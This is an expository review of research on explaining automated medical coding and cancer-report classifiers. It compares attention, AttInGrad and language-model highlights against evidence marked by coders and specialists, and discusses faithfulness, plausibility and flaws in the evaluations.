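Marking evidence is expensive, and every new version of the codes requires new marks. In *An Unsupervised Approach to Achieve Supervised-Level Explainability in Healthcare Records*, Edin, Borgholt and colleagues (2024) therefore tested whether a classifier could produce equally plausible explanations without training on marked evidence.

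They trained several versions of one classifier, a transformer that computes separate attention weights for each code. All versions learned to assign codes from about 47,900 discharge summaries. One version, following a method of Cheng and colleagues, also learned from the coders' marks in 181 of those summaries. Its training minimised the sum

error on the codes + λ × distance between attention weights and marked evidence

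where λ sets how much the second term counts. Edin and colleagues trained each version ten times from different random starting points and tested the explanations on 61 other summaries.

They also introduced AttInGrad, which multiplies two attributions with different weaknesses. For code j and token i, the score is

AttInGrad = Aⱼᵢ × ‖Xᵢ ⊙ ∂fⱼ/∂Xᵢ‖

Xᵢ is the token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it at the input, and fⱼ is the classifier's score for the code. The calculation has four steps:

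1. Read off Aⱼᵢ, the attention weight that code j gives to token i.
2. For each number in Xᵢ, calculate how quickly fⱼ changes as that number changes. This is the gradient, ∂fⱼ/∂Xᵢ.
3. Multiply each number by its gradient (the symbol ⊙), square the products, add them up and take the square root. The result is the token's Input×Gradient score.
4. Multiply the attention weight by the Input×Gradient score.

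Some invented values for the hypertension code show how this helps.

| Token | Attention | Input×Gradient | AttInGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| comma | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.006 |
| "hypertension" | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.020 |
| "admitted" | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.001 |

Attention alone ranks the comma first and Input×Gradient alone ranks "admitted" first, but only "hypertension" scores high on both. The squaring in step 3 discards the sign, so a word that lowers the score for hypertension can receive as high an attribution as one that raises it.

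Tokens without letters or digits, such as commas, made up 32% of the test summaries but only 6% of the marked evidence, yet attention often ranked them among the most important. Edin and colleagues suspect that the classifier's earlier layers store information about neighbouring words at these tokens' positions, and that the positions used vary from one training run to the next. When they set the attributions of all such tokens to zero, attention's F1 against the coders' marks rose from 0.365 to 0.402, while AttInGrad's rose only from 0.415 to 0.424. Suppressing these tokens therefore accounts for much, but not all, of AttInGrad's advantage over attention.

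The next table gives averages over ten training runs. Edin and colleagues calculated comprehensiveness by masking more and more of the top-scoring tokens, up to 100, and sufficiency by keeping only those tokens. Both metrics are the fall in score divided by the original score.

| Classifier trained on | Explanation | F1 with coders' marks | Codes with no highlight | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
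|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codes | Attention | 0.366 | 21.1% | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| Codes and marked evidence | Attention | 0.422 | 13.5% | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| Codes | Input×Gradient | 0.316 | 9.5% | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Codes and marked evidence | Input×Gradient | 0.320 | 7.3% | 0.76 | 0.26 |
| Codes | AttInGrad | 0.415 | 3.0% | 0.86 | 0.22 |
| Codes and marked evidence | AttInGrad | 0.430 | 1.2% | 0.86 | 0.34 |
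| Codes, with token masking | AttInGrad | 0.419 | 2.8% | 0.86 | 0.18 |

Token masking, in the last row, is extra training that teaches the classifier to give the same scores when about 90% of the tokens are hidden. Edin and colleagues hoped this would stop it relying on irrelevant words. Combined with AttInGrad, it matched the F1 of attention trained on marked evidence. Masking itself raised F1 only from 0.415 to 0.419, so nearly all of the improvement came from AttInGrad.

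This result still depended on some marked evidence. An explanation method gives every token a score, and someone has to choose the cut-off above which tokens are highlighted. As Beckh and colleagues point out, Edin and colleagues chose the cut-off that gave the best F1 against coders' marks on 60 further summaries.

Training on marked evidence raised attention's F1 by 0.056 but Input×Gradient's by only 0.004. If the classifier had learned to rely on the words that coders mark, both should have improved. Edin and colleagues infer that the training mostly made attention better at displaying those words and changed the classifier's reasoning little. Jacovi and Goldberg had warned of a similar problem, in which a system learns to show the words a person would choose while deciding on other grounds. Sufficiency scores also worsened for every method after this training, but this is weaker evidence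 because the scores varied widely between runs, and Edin and colleagues criticise earlier work for comparing different models on this type of removal score.

Comparing explanation methods on the same classifier is safer. AttInGrad agreed best with coders and had the best comprehensiveness, but Input×Gradient, which agreed with them least, had the best sufficiency. A developer who chose a method by agreement alone would therefore get the best result on only one of these two tests of faithfulness.

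### Five kinds of match

Beckh and colleagues sorted AttInGrad's highlights into five types because overlap scores mean little to a working coder. In this invented example, the coder marked "severe hypertension" near the start of the summary.

| Type | Definition | Example highlight |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | no token scores above the cut-off | none |
| Exact match | the highlighted tokens are the marked tokens | "severe hypertension" |
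| Proximate match | every marked span contains a highlighted token, and any other highlighted tokens are within ten tokens | "hypertension" |
| Partial match | some overlap, but a marked span has no highlight or a highlighted token is further away | "hypertension" there and again 500 words later |
| No match | no marked token is highlighted | only the mention 500 words later |

They applied this to two of Edin and colleagues' classifiers, one trained on marked evidence and one trained without it, using the training run with the best explanations for each. In roughly 80% of the 586 test cases, the highlights for the classifier trained on marked evidence included at least one correct token. This standard is lenient, because highlights can meet it while including many words that no coder marked. On average over the ten runs, about 60% of the tokens AttInGrad highlighted for that classifier were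 unmarked.

Exact matches were much rarer and were often single, well-defined terms such as "anemia" or "osteoarthritis". Cheng and colleagues had seen the same pattern in 50 outputs from their own classifier, which reproduced 30 of 33 one-token spans exactly but only 3 of 17 longer ones. It might highlight "peptic", for instance, where the coder had marked "peptic ulcer disease", a difference a coder would hardly notice. Words in capitals caused more serious failures. The software splits "HYPERBILIRUBINEMIA" into nine pieces, and neither classifier found the relevant pieces.

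Two members of Beckh's team then read every case in the "no match" group. They judged 46% of the highlights from the classifier trained on marked evidence to be reasonable, and 53% of those from the other. Counting the reasonable highlights as successes would raise the 80% to somewhere below 90%. But the two readers had only basic medical knowledge and compared the highlighted words with the marked words without looking at the context, so they would have accepted "diabetes" in a sentence about the patient's mother. They also applied a strict rule that every marked word needed an equivalent in the highlight, so the true share could be higher or lower.

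Many of the apparent misses are marked terms that the classifier highlighted in a different place. When Cheng and colleagues also scored highlights by wording alone, counting any mention of a marked term, the F1 of their classifier trained on marked evidence rose from 0.430 to 0.568. This method can give too much credit, because "hr" counts as a match for heart rate even where it means hour.

### Smoking "in the distant past", and drugs as evidence

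One MDACE record contains a sentence to the effect that the patient smoked one pack per day for seven years in the distant past. The coder marked only "in the distant past" as evidence for the code for a personal history of nicotine dependence, although that phrase doesn't mention smoking. Beckh and colleagues suggest that a link to a second marked passage may be missing, or that the coder may have marked too little. The first explanation is credible because the annotation software could not join separate passages into one piece of evidence.

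Scoring three possible highlights against this mark gives perverse results.

| Highlight | F1 | Type |
|---|---|---|
| "Smoked one PPD for seven years" | 0 | no match |
| "past" | 0.40 | proximate match |
| the whole sentence | 0.57 | proximate match |

The first highlight scores nothing even though it contains the most useful words, while "past" alone counts as a success even though it supports no code. Beckh and colleagues' rereading of the misses would not have counted the first highlight as correct either, because it contains no equivalent of "distant". Two explanation methods can still be compared despite mistakes like this, since both are scored against the same faulty mark, but an individual score becomes hard to interpret, especially for codes that clinicians document in many different ways. In MDACE, the code for essential hypertension appears 133 times with only 8 different wordings,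 but the smoking-history code appears 20 times with 19.

The classifiers also highlighted drugs. For a hypertension code they highlighted "ACE", from the ACE inhibitors that lower blood pressure, and for shingles the antiviral "acyclovir". Beckh and colleagues doubt that either should count as evidence. Doctors prescribe many drugs for more than one condition. They argue that a drug the patient took before admission suggests a disease but shouldn't be the main evidence for it, and that a drug started after the diagnosis doesn't explain the diagnosis.

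That last point is right about the diagnosis but not about the classifier. A classifier reads the finished summary, which contains both the diagnosis and the treatment, so a drug given on the last day can still raise the score. A removal test could check whether it does, and if so, "acyclovir" is a faithful highlight. Whether it is also good evidence depends on who marks the record. Li and colleagues, who criticised MDACE's sparse marks, had medical professionals mark medications as evidence in their own dataset, so a highlight that is an error in MDACE could be correct there.

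### Wrongly predicted codes go unscored

Coders mark evidence only for codes they assign. This determines which highlights anyone can score.

| | Coders assigned the code | Coders did not assign the code |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier predicted it | highlight scored, and shown to users | highlight not scored, but shown to users |
| Classifier did not predict it | highlight scored, but not shown to users | nothing to score or show |

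An attribution method can produce a highlight for any code, including one the classifier rejects. Cheng and colleagues, Edin and colleagues, and Beckh and colleagues all scored highlights for every code the coders had assigned, whether or not the classifier predicted it. This has the advantage of testing every classifier on the same spans. But in Beckh and colleagues' test, the classifier trained on marked evidence predicted the code in only 374 of the 586 cases. A working coder would not see the highlights scored in the other 212.

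Including missed codes lowers the scores. For the classifier trained on codes alone, AttInGrad's F1 was 0.415 overall, 0.439 on correctly predicted codes and 0.357 on missed ones. Coders would therefore see somewhat better highlights on correct codes than the overall figure suggests.

The larger problem is the unscored group. Zhang and colleagues tested their language model on MDACE with the full set of about 70,000 ICD-10 codes, and the coders had not assigned 43% of the codes it predicted. The share was 52% for the system in *KREL* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). Some of these codes may be defensible, since the two MDACE teams had few codes in common. But many must be wrong, and MDACE contains no evidence against which to judge their highlights.

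A convincing highlight does the most harm in these cases. If the highlight for a correct code is poor, the coder spends a minute searching, but a convincing highlight for a wrong code can put the error on the bill. For example, a summary might describe how doctors first suspected pneumonia, then report two pages later that they excluded it. If the software assigns pneumonia and highlights "started on antibiotics for pneumonia", a hurried coder may accept the code without reading on.

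For a wrong code, it may be best to show no highlight, because its absence would warn the coder. Edin and colleagues instead count codes without a highlight as failures, and AttInGrad reduced their share to between 1% and 3%. This makes sense as long as the test includes only codes that coders assigned. If it included wrong codes, the same measure would reward a method for always highlighting something. By contrast, when Zhang and colleagues collected training examples, they let a language model report that it had found no evidence for a code.

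Beckh and colleagues recommend that researchers at least report how many predicted codes the evaluation leaves out. Researchers would learn more by showing coders the highlights for wrong codes and counting how many of those codes the coders accept. The rating studies described earlier do not provide that count, because neither Mullenbach and colleagues nor Kim and colleagues reported ratings for wrong predictions separately.

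### The argument from the coder's purpose

Edin and colleagues conclude that researchers should put faithfulness first, because a plausible but unfaithful explanation may persuade a coder to accept a wrong code. But there is a good case for putting plausibility first in medical coding.

A bill is correct if the patient's record supports its codes. An insurer who disputes a code wants to see where a doctor documented the condition, not how the software came to suggest it. Suppose a classifier assigns heart failure only because the patient came from the fictional Northfield Hospital, but the explanation highlights "acute systolic heart failure". The coder checks that passage and correctly approves the code. A faithful highlight would mark "Northfield Hospital" and leave the coder to search 2,000 words for the same passage, so the unfaithful highlight is better for checking this code.

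On this view, the highlight is a search result, and matching text to code descriptions would do as well as any classifier if it found the right passages. Beckh and colleagues found that this would work for some codes, such as those for snoring and pericardial effusion, but for most codes the marked evidence shared almost no words with the description.

Professional coders also seem able to reject bad evidence, as those in Kim and colleagues' study did. However, judging snippets was their only task, and a coder with a queue of bills to process may be less careful.

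A classifier's explanation can be both faithful and plausible even when its code is wrong. In the pneumonia example, a classifier could have relied on "started on antibiotics for pneumonia" and overlooked the later correction. Highlighting that phrase would accurately show its reasoning and could still convince a coder who didn't read the rest of the summary. Edin and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that a wrong classifier's explanation can look plausible only if it doesn't reflect the classifier's actual reasoning.

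The argument from the coder's purpose therefore holds only if the coder checks the record, including passages that count against the code. Highlighting supporting words does not direct the coder to those passages. If a hospital lets coders approve any code whose highlight looks right, or sends confident predictions straight to billing, the highlight becomes a reason to trust the classifier rather than just a search result.

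The argument also doesn't help with codes the classifier misses. The coder gets no highlight for these and has to find the condition unaided, or the hospital isn't paid for treating it. Developers who want to know why the classifier missed a code need a faithful account of what lowered that code's score.

It also leaves out whoever decides whether to keep using the software. A coder can correctly approve a hundred heart-failure codes, each with good evidence in the record, without learning that the classifier depends on the name Northfield. If Northfield later begins referring other kinds of patients, the classifier will make errors that no one could have predicted from those approvals.

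## Language models and code classifiers compared on evidence marked by medical professionals

A highlight that only has to lead a coder to the right passage need not come from the classifier. A general-purpose language model can be given a code and quote the text that supports it. Li and colleagues, who had criticised MDACE's sparse marks, compared language models with three ICD classifiers at finding the evidence that medical annotators had marked. The best language model scored about four times as high as the best classifier, though part of that gap comes from how the study scored highlights of very different lengths. The language model's highlights also don't show why a classifier chose a code.

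### How the annotators marked RD-IV-10

The comparison uses a new dataset, RD-IV-10, of 150 discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV. An annotator with a bachelor's degree in medicine marked all 150, and a second with a master's degree marked some of the codes in 13 of them as a check. They saw each summary beside the codes the hospital had assigned, and highlighted every word, phrase or sentence that they believed supported each code. Under the guidelines, they could decide how much of a sentence to include and whether a drug counts as evidence for a disease. The dataset has 5,391 highlighted passages, averaging 5.44 tokens, for 2,223 codes.

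Li and colleagues criticise MDACE partly because its coders used ICD-10, while the usual MIMIC-III classifiers use the older ICD-9, so researchers have to convert the codes automatically. On average, the converted codes overlap with the hospital's by only 37%. When Li and colleagues tested a classifier called PLM-ICD on the same admissions, 78% of its eight top-scoring codes per admission matched the hospital's codes and 55% matched MDACE's.

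This mismatch makes MDACE harder to use for testing a classifier trained on the hospital's codes, but it does not mean MDACE's codes are wrong. Cheng and colleagues' professional coders confirmed fewer than half of the hospital's original codes. RD-IV-10 keeps the hospital's codes, including any mistakes. Its annotators found no supporting text for 199 of the 2,422 codes, most often for a personal history of nicotine dependence. Li and colleagues mainly blame coding errors. Hospital coders also read the whole record, so some of the evidence may be in documents the annotators never saw.

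They also complain that MDACE usually has one piece of evidence per code. For long-term use of antiplatelet drugs, an MDACE coder marked "plavix 75mg" but not the same drug under its generic name, clopidogrel, in the discharge medications. In another patient's summary, RD-IV-10 has Plavix, clopidogrel and aspirin marked in several places for that code. The complaint applies to MDACE's Inpatient marks but not to the Profee team's, which average 3.4 passages per code, compared with 2.4 in RD-IV-10.

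The additional marks in RD-IV-10 do not always improve the evidence. For the same antiplatelet code, they include a sentence about the patient declining cardiac catheterisation. Li and colleagues defend it as indirect evidence, but it doesn't establish that he takes any drug. For the separate code for long-term use of anticoagulants, the marks correctly include warfarin but also include aspirin and clopidogrel, which are antiplatelet drugs. Li and colleagues report the annotators' medical degrees but mention no professional coding experience.

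In this small check, the two annotators' token choices agreed with an F1 of 53%. The second annotator had marked 80% of the tokens the first chose, but the first, who marked the whole dataset, had marked only 44% of the tokens the second considered evidence. Agreement on exact passages was lower, at 32%, partly because trivial differences counted as disagreements, such as a trailing space after "MRSA UTI".

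As in MDACE, a highlight that falls outside the annotators' marks may still be good evidence. In one summary coded for an inflammatory disorder of the scrotum, the language model Gemini 2 Flash highlighted "right scrotal fluctuance", which Li and colleagues say the annotator had overlooked.

### Seven sources of highlights

Li and colleagues gave each language model a summary, one of its assigned codes and the code's description, and asked for the exact passages related to the code. They repeated this for every code, because Gemini returned incomplete answers when given all the codes at once. The models sometimes misquoted the summary, so a program matched each quotation to the closest passage and discarded poor matches.

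The three classifiers were CAML, LAAT and PLM-ICD. All calculate separate attention weights for each code, but LAAT processes the text with a recurrent network and PLM-ICD with a transformer pre-trained on medical text. Each classifier's highlights were the tokens with the largest weights.

The simplest method, entity linking, used phrases that other annotators had already linked to terms in SNOMED CT, a standard medical vocabulary. Li and colleagues translated those terms into ICD codes. Only 64 of the 150 summaries had such links, so the main comparison covers just those.

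The scores below ignore position, so highlighting any mention of a marked word counts as a match. The last column, calculated from the published counts, gives the highest F1 each source could have reached with highlights of the same length.

| Source | Precision | Recall | F1 | Highest possible F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2 Flash | 26.7% | 61.9% | 37.3% | 60% |
| LLaMA 3.3 | 24.4% | 62.0% | 35.0% | 57% |
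| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 15.9% | 72.3% | 26.0% | 36% |
| PLM-ICD | 4.8% | 56.4% | 8.8% | 16% |
| LAAT | 3.9% | 50.4% | 7.2% | 14% |
| CAML | 3.5% | 43.0% | 6.5% | 15% |
| Entity linking | 8.9% | 4.7% | 6.1% | 69% |

LLaMA's result is useful for hospitals that cannot send records to an outside company. A compressed version of the model that needs about 40 GB of memory still scored 34.1%. Entity linking did badly partly because codes had to be translated between vocabularies. In one summary, it assigned every mention of "fall" to the code for repeated falls, but the hospital had used a code for a fall caused by slipping, tripping or stumbling.

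### How length limits F1

The classifiers' low scores owe a lot to the length of their highlights. With 2.4 passages of 5.44 tokens, a code in RD-IV-10 has about 13 marked tokens on average. If a classifier highlights 200 tokens for a code and catches all 13, its recall is perfect, but

F1 = 2 × 13 / (200 + 13) = 0.12

Even a perfect ranking of the tokens could therefore score only about 12%. This limit applies because the classifier highlighted 200 tokens per code, as the appendix shows, rather than 200 for the whole summary. At that setting, CAML selected 194,791 tokens in the 64 summaries, enough for about 15 sets of 200 in each. One set per summary would have come to at most 12,800 tokens.

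The classifiers' main scores match the appendix's figures for the top 10% of tokens, or roughly 155 to 190 tokens per code, although Li and colleagues label them as 200-token results. With 200 tokens, the scores are slightly lower, at 8.5% for PLM-ICD, 6.4% for LAAT and 5.9% for CAML.

Shorter highlights score much better. The next table gives scores for a version of PLM-ICD trained on the 50 most common codes. Only the number of highlighted tokens changes from row to row.

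| Tokens highlighted per code | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2.9% | 59.9% | 5.6% |
| 150 | 3.5% | 56.9% | 6.6% |
| 100 | 4.5% | 51.7% | 8.3% |
| 50 | 7.1% | 43.8% | 12.2% |

The smallest selection in the study is 50 tokens, about four times the length of the average expert marking. In a related test on 139 summaries, PLM-ICD scored 12.0% at this length and Gemini 2 Flash scored 31.4%. Judging by the published precision and recall, even a perfect 50-token highlight would have scored only about 29%, so PLM-ICD could not have beaten Gemini with any attention weights.

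Edin and colleagues chose a cut-off to suit coders' marks, and attention in their similar classifier reached an F1 of about 37% on MDACE. The datasets differ too much for a direct comparison, but the result suggests that a better cut-off would close some of the gap.

The amount of text a language model quotes also affects its ranking. Gemini 1.5 Pro found more of the marked words than Gemini 2 Flash, but scored lower because it quoted about twice as much text. Inexact quotations can also lower a model's score, because the matching program can assign them to long stretches of the summary. In a separate run, Gemini 2 Flash scored 41.0% when Li and colleagues kept only exact quotations and 21.2% when they kept all quotations.

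Gemini would probably still do better if the highlights were of equal length. In the test on 139 summaries, 24% of the words it highlighted were marked, compared with 7% of PLM-ICD's at 50 tokens. Ignoring position also inflates the scores of long highlights, because they include common words such as "the" and "patient" that occur in marked sentences too. When the position has to match as well, recall in the main comparison falls to 51% for Gemini and 32% for PLM-ICD. But a random tenth of the text would contain only about 10% of the marked tokens, compared with PLM-ICD's 32%, so Li and colleagues go too far when they describe its highlights as randomly distributed.

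Gemini always received the hospital's codes, but CAML and LAAT each seem to have been scored on the codes they predicted, which would be another disadvantage for the classifiers. At the 200-token setting, the two highlighted different total numbers of tokens in the same summaries, which suggests that they were not working from the same codes. Highlights for wrong codes would then lower precision, and failing to highlight the evidence for missed codes would lower recall.

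The scoring by position may also be faulty. As CAML's selection grows from 1,600 to 2,000 tokens, the number of correctly placed tokens falls from 5,953 to 5,404. This should be impossible, because the larger selection contains every token in the smaller one.

### Evidence for the code and reasons for the prediction

Li and colleagues tested the classifiers' faithfulness by cutting the summaries down to the 200 tokens with the largest attention weights, or by removing those tokens. They then measured what share of a classifier's eight top-scoring codes the hospital had assigned.

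| Classifier | Whole summary | Only the top 200 tokens | Without the top 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAAT | 69.0% | 60.5% | 18.7% |
| PLM-ICD | 69.8% | 63.1% | 36.3% |
| CAML | 66.1% | 48.4% | 54.8% |

Removing 84% of the text but keeping LAAT's top tokens lowers its score by only 8.5 points, while removing those tokens lowers it by 50 points, even though 86% of the text remains. Its attention weights therefore identify words it depends on, although the annotators marked few of them. PLM-ICD shows the same pattern less strongly. Li and colleagues suggest that PLM-ICD's pre-training helps it extract useful information from the remaining text.

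CAML's weights are a poorer guide on these records, since it does better without its top 200 tokens than with only those tokens. On the older MIMIC-III records, however, removing the top 200 tokens cut its precision roughly in half, to 33%. This result partly supplies the removal test missing from Mullenbach and colleagues' study, though 200 tokens is far more text than their four-word phrases.

The test measures how much the highlighted words help a classifier choose *correct* codes, whereas DeYoung and colleagues' version measures the change in the model's own score. If a highlight shows why a classifier chose a wrong code, deleting those words could remove the code and raise precision. The highlight would then look unfaithful on the first test even though it had identified the cause.

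Gemini has no row in this table because it played no part in the classifiers' predictions. Its prompt contains a summary and a code, but no information about any classifier that may have predicted the code. Like description matching in the 2018 study, it can find good evidence for a code without showing why a classifier predicted it.

Gemini's task was also almost the same as the annotators': both were given a code and looked for text that supported it. The classifiers had to choose from thousands of codes, and their attention weights are a by-product of that choice. Gemini's high score is therefore good evidence that a language model can help coders find relevant passages. A newer model would probably find them more reliably, but it would have no more information about why PLM-ICD assigned the code.

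Gemini's passages might still be the ones that PLM-ICD's prediction depends on. Researchers could test this by deleting them from the summary and measuring how far PLM-ICD's score for the code falls. Li and colleagues do not report this test.

The paper also doesn't report what Gemini highlighted for the 199 codes without supporting text. The prompt is a request for related passages, with no option to answer that there are none. If Gemini often quoted something anyway, its highlights could make a wrong code look well supported.

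### What Gemini learned from expert examples

For each of the five most frequent codes, Li and colleagues next added the annotators' marks from five summaries to the prompt and tested Gemini 2 Flash on the remaining summaries. In the table, each arrow points from the result without examples to the result with them.

| Code | Summaries tested | Words highlighted | Of these, marked by the annotators | F1 |
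|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypertension | 55 | 411 → 152 | 80 → 78 | 32.2% → 66.4% |
| High blood lipids | 50 | 125 → 75 | 57 → 52 | 59.7% → 78.2% |
| Atrial fibrillation | 11 | 164 → 84 | 35 → 34 | 34.8% → 56.2% |
| Type 2 diabetes | 17 | 186 → 152 | 44 → 45 | 37.4% → 44.8% |
| Long-term anticoagulants | 17 | 354 → 413 | 134 → 186 | 43.3% → 54.8% |

For the first four codes, the examples led Gemini to quote shorter passages but did not help it find more evidence. The examples for hypertension were terms such as "HTN" and "Essential hypertension", and Gemini began quoting only the term. Shorter quotes save a coder some reading, but the doubled F1 for hypertension does not mean that Gemini became twice as good at finding evidence of it.

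Gemini found substantially more of the marked words only for anticoagulants. But the examples for that code included aspirin and clopidogrel, so part of the improvement may come from copying the annotators' mistake of marking these antiplatelet drugs as anticoagulants. Highlighting aspirin would raise Gemini's F1 score wherever the annotators had also marked it.

### Training on Gemini's highlights

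Gemini can mark evidence far more cheaply than people can. Li and colleagues had it highlight evidence in about 122,000 summaries and used the results to train other models.

In one experiment, they trained PLM-ICD to place its attention on the words Gemini had highlighted. For each code, training minimised the sum

error on the codes − Σᵢ [Mᵢ log αᵢ + (1 − Mᵢ) log(1 − αᵢ)]

Here αᵢ is the attention weight on token i, and Mᵢ is 1 if Gemini highlighted the token and 0 otherwise. The second part penalises small weights on highlighted tokens and large weights on other tokens. Since the weights for a code add up to 1, the penalty is smallest when the highlighted tokens have equal weights and the others have zero weight.

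The effect was small. With 50 tokens highlighted per code, F1 against the annotators' marks rose from 12.2% to 13.2%. With 200 tokens, it fell from 5.6% to 5.5%. Coding performance barely changed. Macro F1, the unweighted average over codes, went from 68.2% to 67.9%. Edin and colleagues had gained more than five points by training attention on coders' marks from only 181 summaries. But they used a tuned cut-off, so the difference may be due as much to the scoring as to the quality of Gemini's marks.

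It is unclear whether the extra training changed what information PLM-ICD uses to assign codes. Moving the attention changes how the classifier calculates each code's score, but the transformer has already mixed information between tokens. The classifier could therefore attend to "ejection fraction" while still relying on the name of the fictional Northfield Hospital.

Edin and colleagues found signs of this kind of problem when they trained on coders' marks. Li and colleagues report no faithfulness results for their retrained classifier, and its almost unchanged coding performance doesn't show whether it has the same problem.

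In the other experiment, Li and colleagues changed the task by training an entity-recognition model, which labels each token with a code or as irrelevant. A summary receives a code because the model has attached that code to some of its words. They trained this model on 5,000 summaries with Gemini's highlights, and retrained PLM-ICD on a set of the same size for comparison.

| Measure | PLM-ICD, 50 tokens | Entity recognition | Gemini 2 Flash |
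|---|---|---|---|
| F1 for marked words | 12.0% | 27.0% | 31.4% |
| F1 for exact passages | 4.1% | 26.5% | 18.2% |
| Macro F1 on codes | 61.1% | 53.5% | received the codes |
| Micro F1 on codes | 68.2% | 67.8% | received the codes |

The entity-recognition model matched the annotators' markings far better than PLM-ICD did. It also matched exact passages better than Gemini, its teacher model. Li and colleagues think it learned consistent patterns from many examples and so recovered passages that Gemini sometimes missed. It highlighted far fewer words than Gemini. It found only 21% of the words the annotators marked, compared with Gemini's 46%, but 37% of the words it highlighted were marked, compared with 24% for Gemini.

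The model's macro F1 on codes was 7.6 points lower than PLM-ICD's, or about 12% in relative terms. Micro F1, which pools all the predictions and so gives common codes more weight, was nearly the same. The loss therefore seems to fall mainly on the less common of the 50 codes. The model found 76% of the assigned codes, compared with 69% for PLM-ICD, but its precision was 61%, compared with 68%. A hospital using it would miss fewer codes than one using PLM-ICD but would have more wrong ones to reject.

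Here the training affects the model's predictions as well as its highlights, because the model cannot assign a code without highlighting something for it. This is an advantage over attention, but the highlighted words may not be the whole reason for the code. The model reads up to 256 tokens at once, and its label for "ejection fraction" can depend on any of them, including "Northfield Hospital". Text outside those tokens should not affect the label, which rules out influence from a hospital name on another page but also from a later sentence ruling out the diagnosis.

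A language model that assigns a code can also write the explanation. *DeepICD-R1* (2026) uses more than 90,000 machine-generated reasoning traces, based on MIMIC-IV admission notes, to help train smaller language models to predict ICD-10 codes. Its reinforcement learning rewards a prediction according to how much of the code is right, from the chapter down to the full code. This encourages correct predictions, but an outcome reward cannot distinguish reasoning that led to the code from an explanation that is merely plausible.

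## Training a cancer report classifier on specialists' highlights

Edin and colleagues had only a small set of coders' marks to train a classifier on, but Metzner, Gao and colleagues (2025) had 99,125 highlights by cancer specialists. In *Can Human Clinical Rationales Improve the Performance and Explainability of Clinical Text*, they tested whether adding these highlights to the training data would make a classifier more accurate and its attention more like a specialist's. The highlights helped a little, but adding the same number of ordinary labelled reports helped more.

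The classifier assigns a pathology report, which describes a tissue sample, to one of 69 primary sites. The primary site is the organ where the cancer began, so the correct site for a liver biopsy containing colon cancer is the colon. The study used 128,649 reports from New Jersey, Louisiana and Utah, whose cancer registries belong to SEER (Surveillance, Epidemiology, and End Results), a programme of the US National Cancer Institute.

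### How quality control produced the highlights

The registries already use a system that automatically codes four items in each report: the site, the side of the body, the tissue type and whether the tumour is malignant. According to SEER's *NCI-DOE Tools* (2023), a report goes to a person if the system has low confidence in any item. The system codes the rest by itself, and staff check about 10% of those. Metzner and colleagues state that a specialist who disagreed with the system's first choice had to enter the correct diagnosis and highlight the supporting text, or write a comment if no text supported it.

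Highlights collected this way would over-represent reports on which the system was confident but wrong. They would also leave out reports that were difficult for the system and those in which no passage supports the diagnosis.

But disagreements over the site probably don't account for all the highlights. The registries had 172,120 reports with highlights for the site, and the pool that supplied most of the test reports contained about 1.57 million. If specialists had checked a tenth of the reports and highlighted only disagreements, that many highlights would require them to disagree with nearly everything they checked. The software manual, SEER's *Annotation Tasks* (2020), suggests two other sources. In one mode, coders may highlight text even when they agree with the system. In another, coders who keep their own codes after a disagreement must highlight text for each item, so a dispute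 about tissue type could also produce a highlight for the site.

Metzner and colleagues acknowledge a sampling bias. It affects the whole experiment because all 87,252 training reports have a highlight, while 19,566 of the 22,012 test reports come from the general pool. The mix of states also differs, with New Jersey supplying 83% of the training reports but only 49% of the test reports.

### More highlights or more reports

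Both classifiers use Clinical-Longformer, a transformer pre-trained on medical text, and read up to 4,096 tokens. The base model condenses the report into one vector and uses that vector to compute a probability for each site. The second model adds an attention mechanism that weighs phrases as well as single words before the model chooses a site. The same team introduced this mechanism in *Deformable phrase level attention*.

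Metzner and colleagues added each highlight to the training data as a separate example with its report's label. For example, the classifier might train on a 600-word report labelled "breast" and also on a four-word highlight from it with the same label. They tested it only on full reports.

They compared this with training on the reports alone and with adding only the highlights that passed a lenient or a strict quality filter. As a control, they added 96,679 other labelled reports with the same distribution of cancer sites as the highlights.

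| Added to the 87,252 reports | Base model: accuracy | Base model: macro F1 | Phrase-level model: accuracy | Phrase-level model: macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.885 | 0.567 | 0.900 | 0.597 |
| All 96,679 highlights | 0.888 | 0.571 | 0.904 | 0.617 |
| 94,176 highlights (lenient filter) | 0.890 | 0.586 | 0.904 | 0.620 |
| 80,950 highlights (strict filter) | 0.888 | 0.580 | 0.904 | 0.610 |
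| 96,679 more reports | 0.903 | 0.611 | 0.908 | 0.625 |

For the base model, adding all the highlights led to about 70 more correct answers on the 22,012 test reports, while adding more reports led to about 400 more. The highlights helped the phrase-level model more. They raised its accuracy half as much as adding more reports did, and its macro F1 about 70% as much.

Without the control, these results would support the conclusion in the abstract of Metzner's (2024) dissertation, *Improving Performance of Clinical Text Classification Models with Attention Mechanisms and Rationales*, that rationales can improve both performance and interpretability.

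But the control may also favour the extra reports. Metzner and colleagues chose them at random, apparently from the general pool that also supplied most of the test reports. If so, the extra reports resembled the test reports more closely than the original training reports did, and probably included more from Louisiana and Utah. Some of their advantage would then come from correcting the bias in the training data, which more highlights from the same New Jersey reports could not do.

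### Adding only a few highlights

Metzner and colleagues also tried adding 100, 500 or 1,000 highlights for each of ten common cancer sites. They call this a low-resource scenario, but the classifiers still trained on all 87,252 reports, so only the highlights were scarce. The results don't show whether highlights would help a hospital with only a few hundred labelled reports.

Overall performance mostly stayed the same or fell slightly. The phrase-level model's macro F1 dropped from 0.597 to between 0.583 and 0.590. Results for individual sites followed no clear pattern, as these F1 scores for the base model show.

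| Site | No highlights | 100 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stomach | 0.789 | 0.787 | 0.781 | 0.766 |
| Prostate | 0.816 | 0.829 | 0.845 | 0.836 |
| Kidney | 0.521 | 0.522 | 0.554 | 0.432 |
| Thyroid | 0 | 0.226 | 0.222 | 0.089 |

Metzner and colleagues suggest that the highlights may conflict with patterns the model learns from full reports, or that highlights for one site may interfere with another. Training may also be unstable. Without highlights, the base model failed altogether on thyroid cancer, despite 1,500 training reports for that site.

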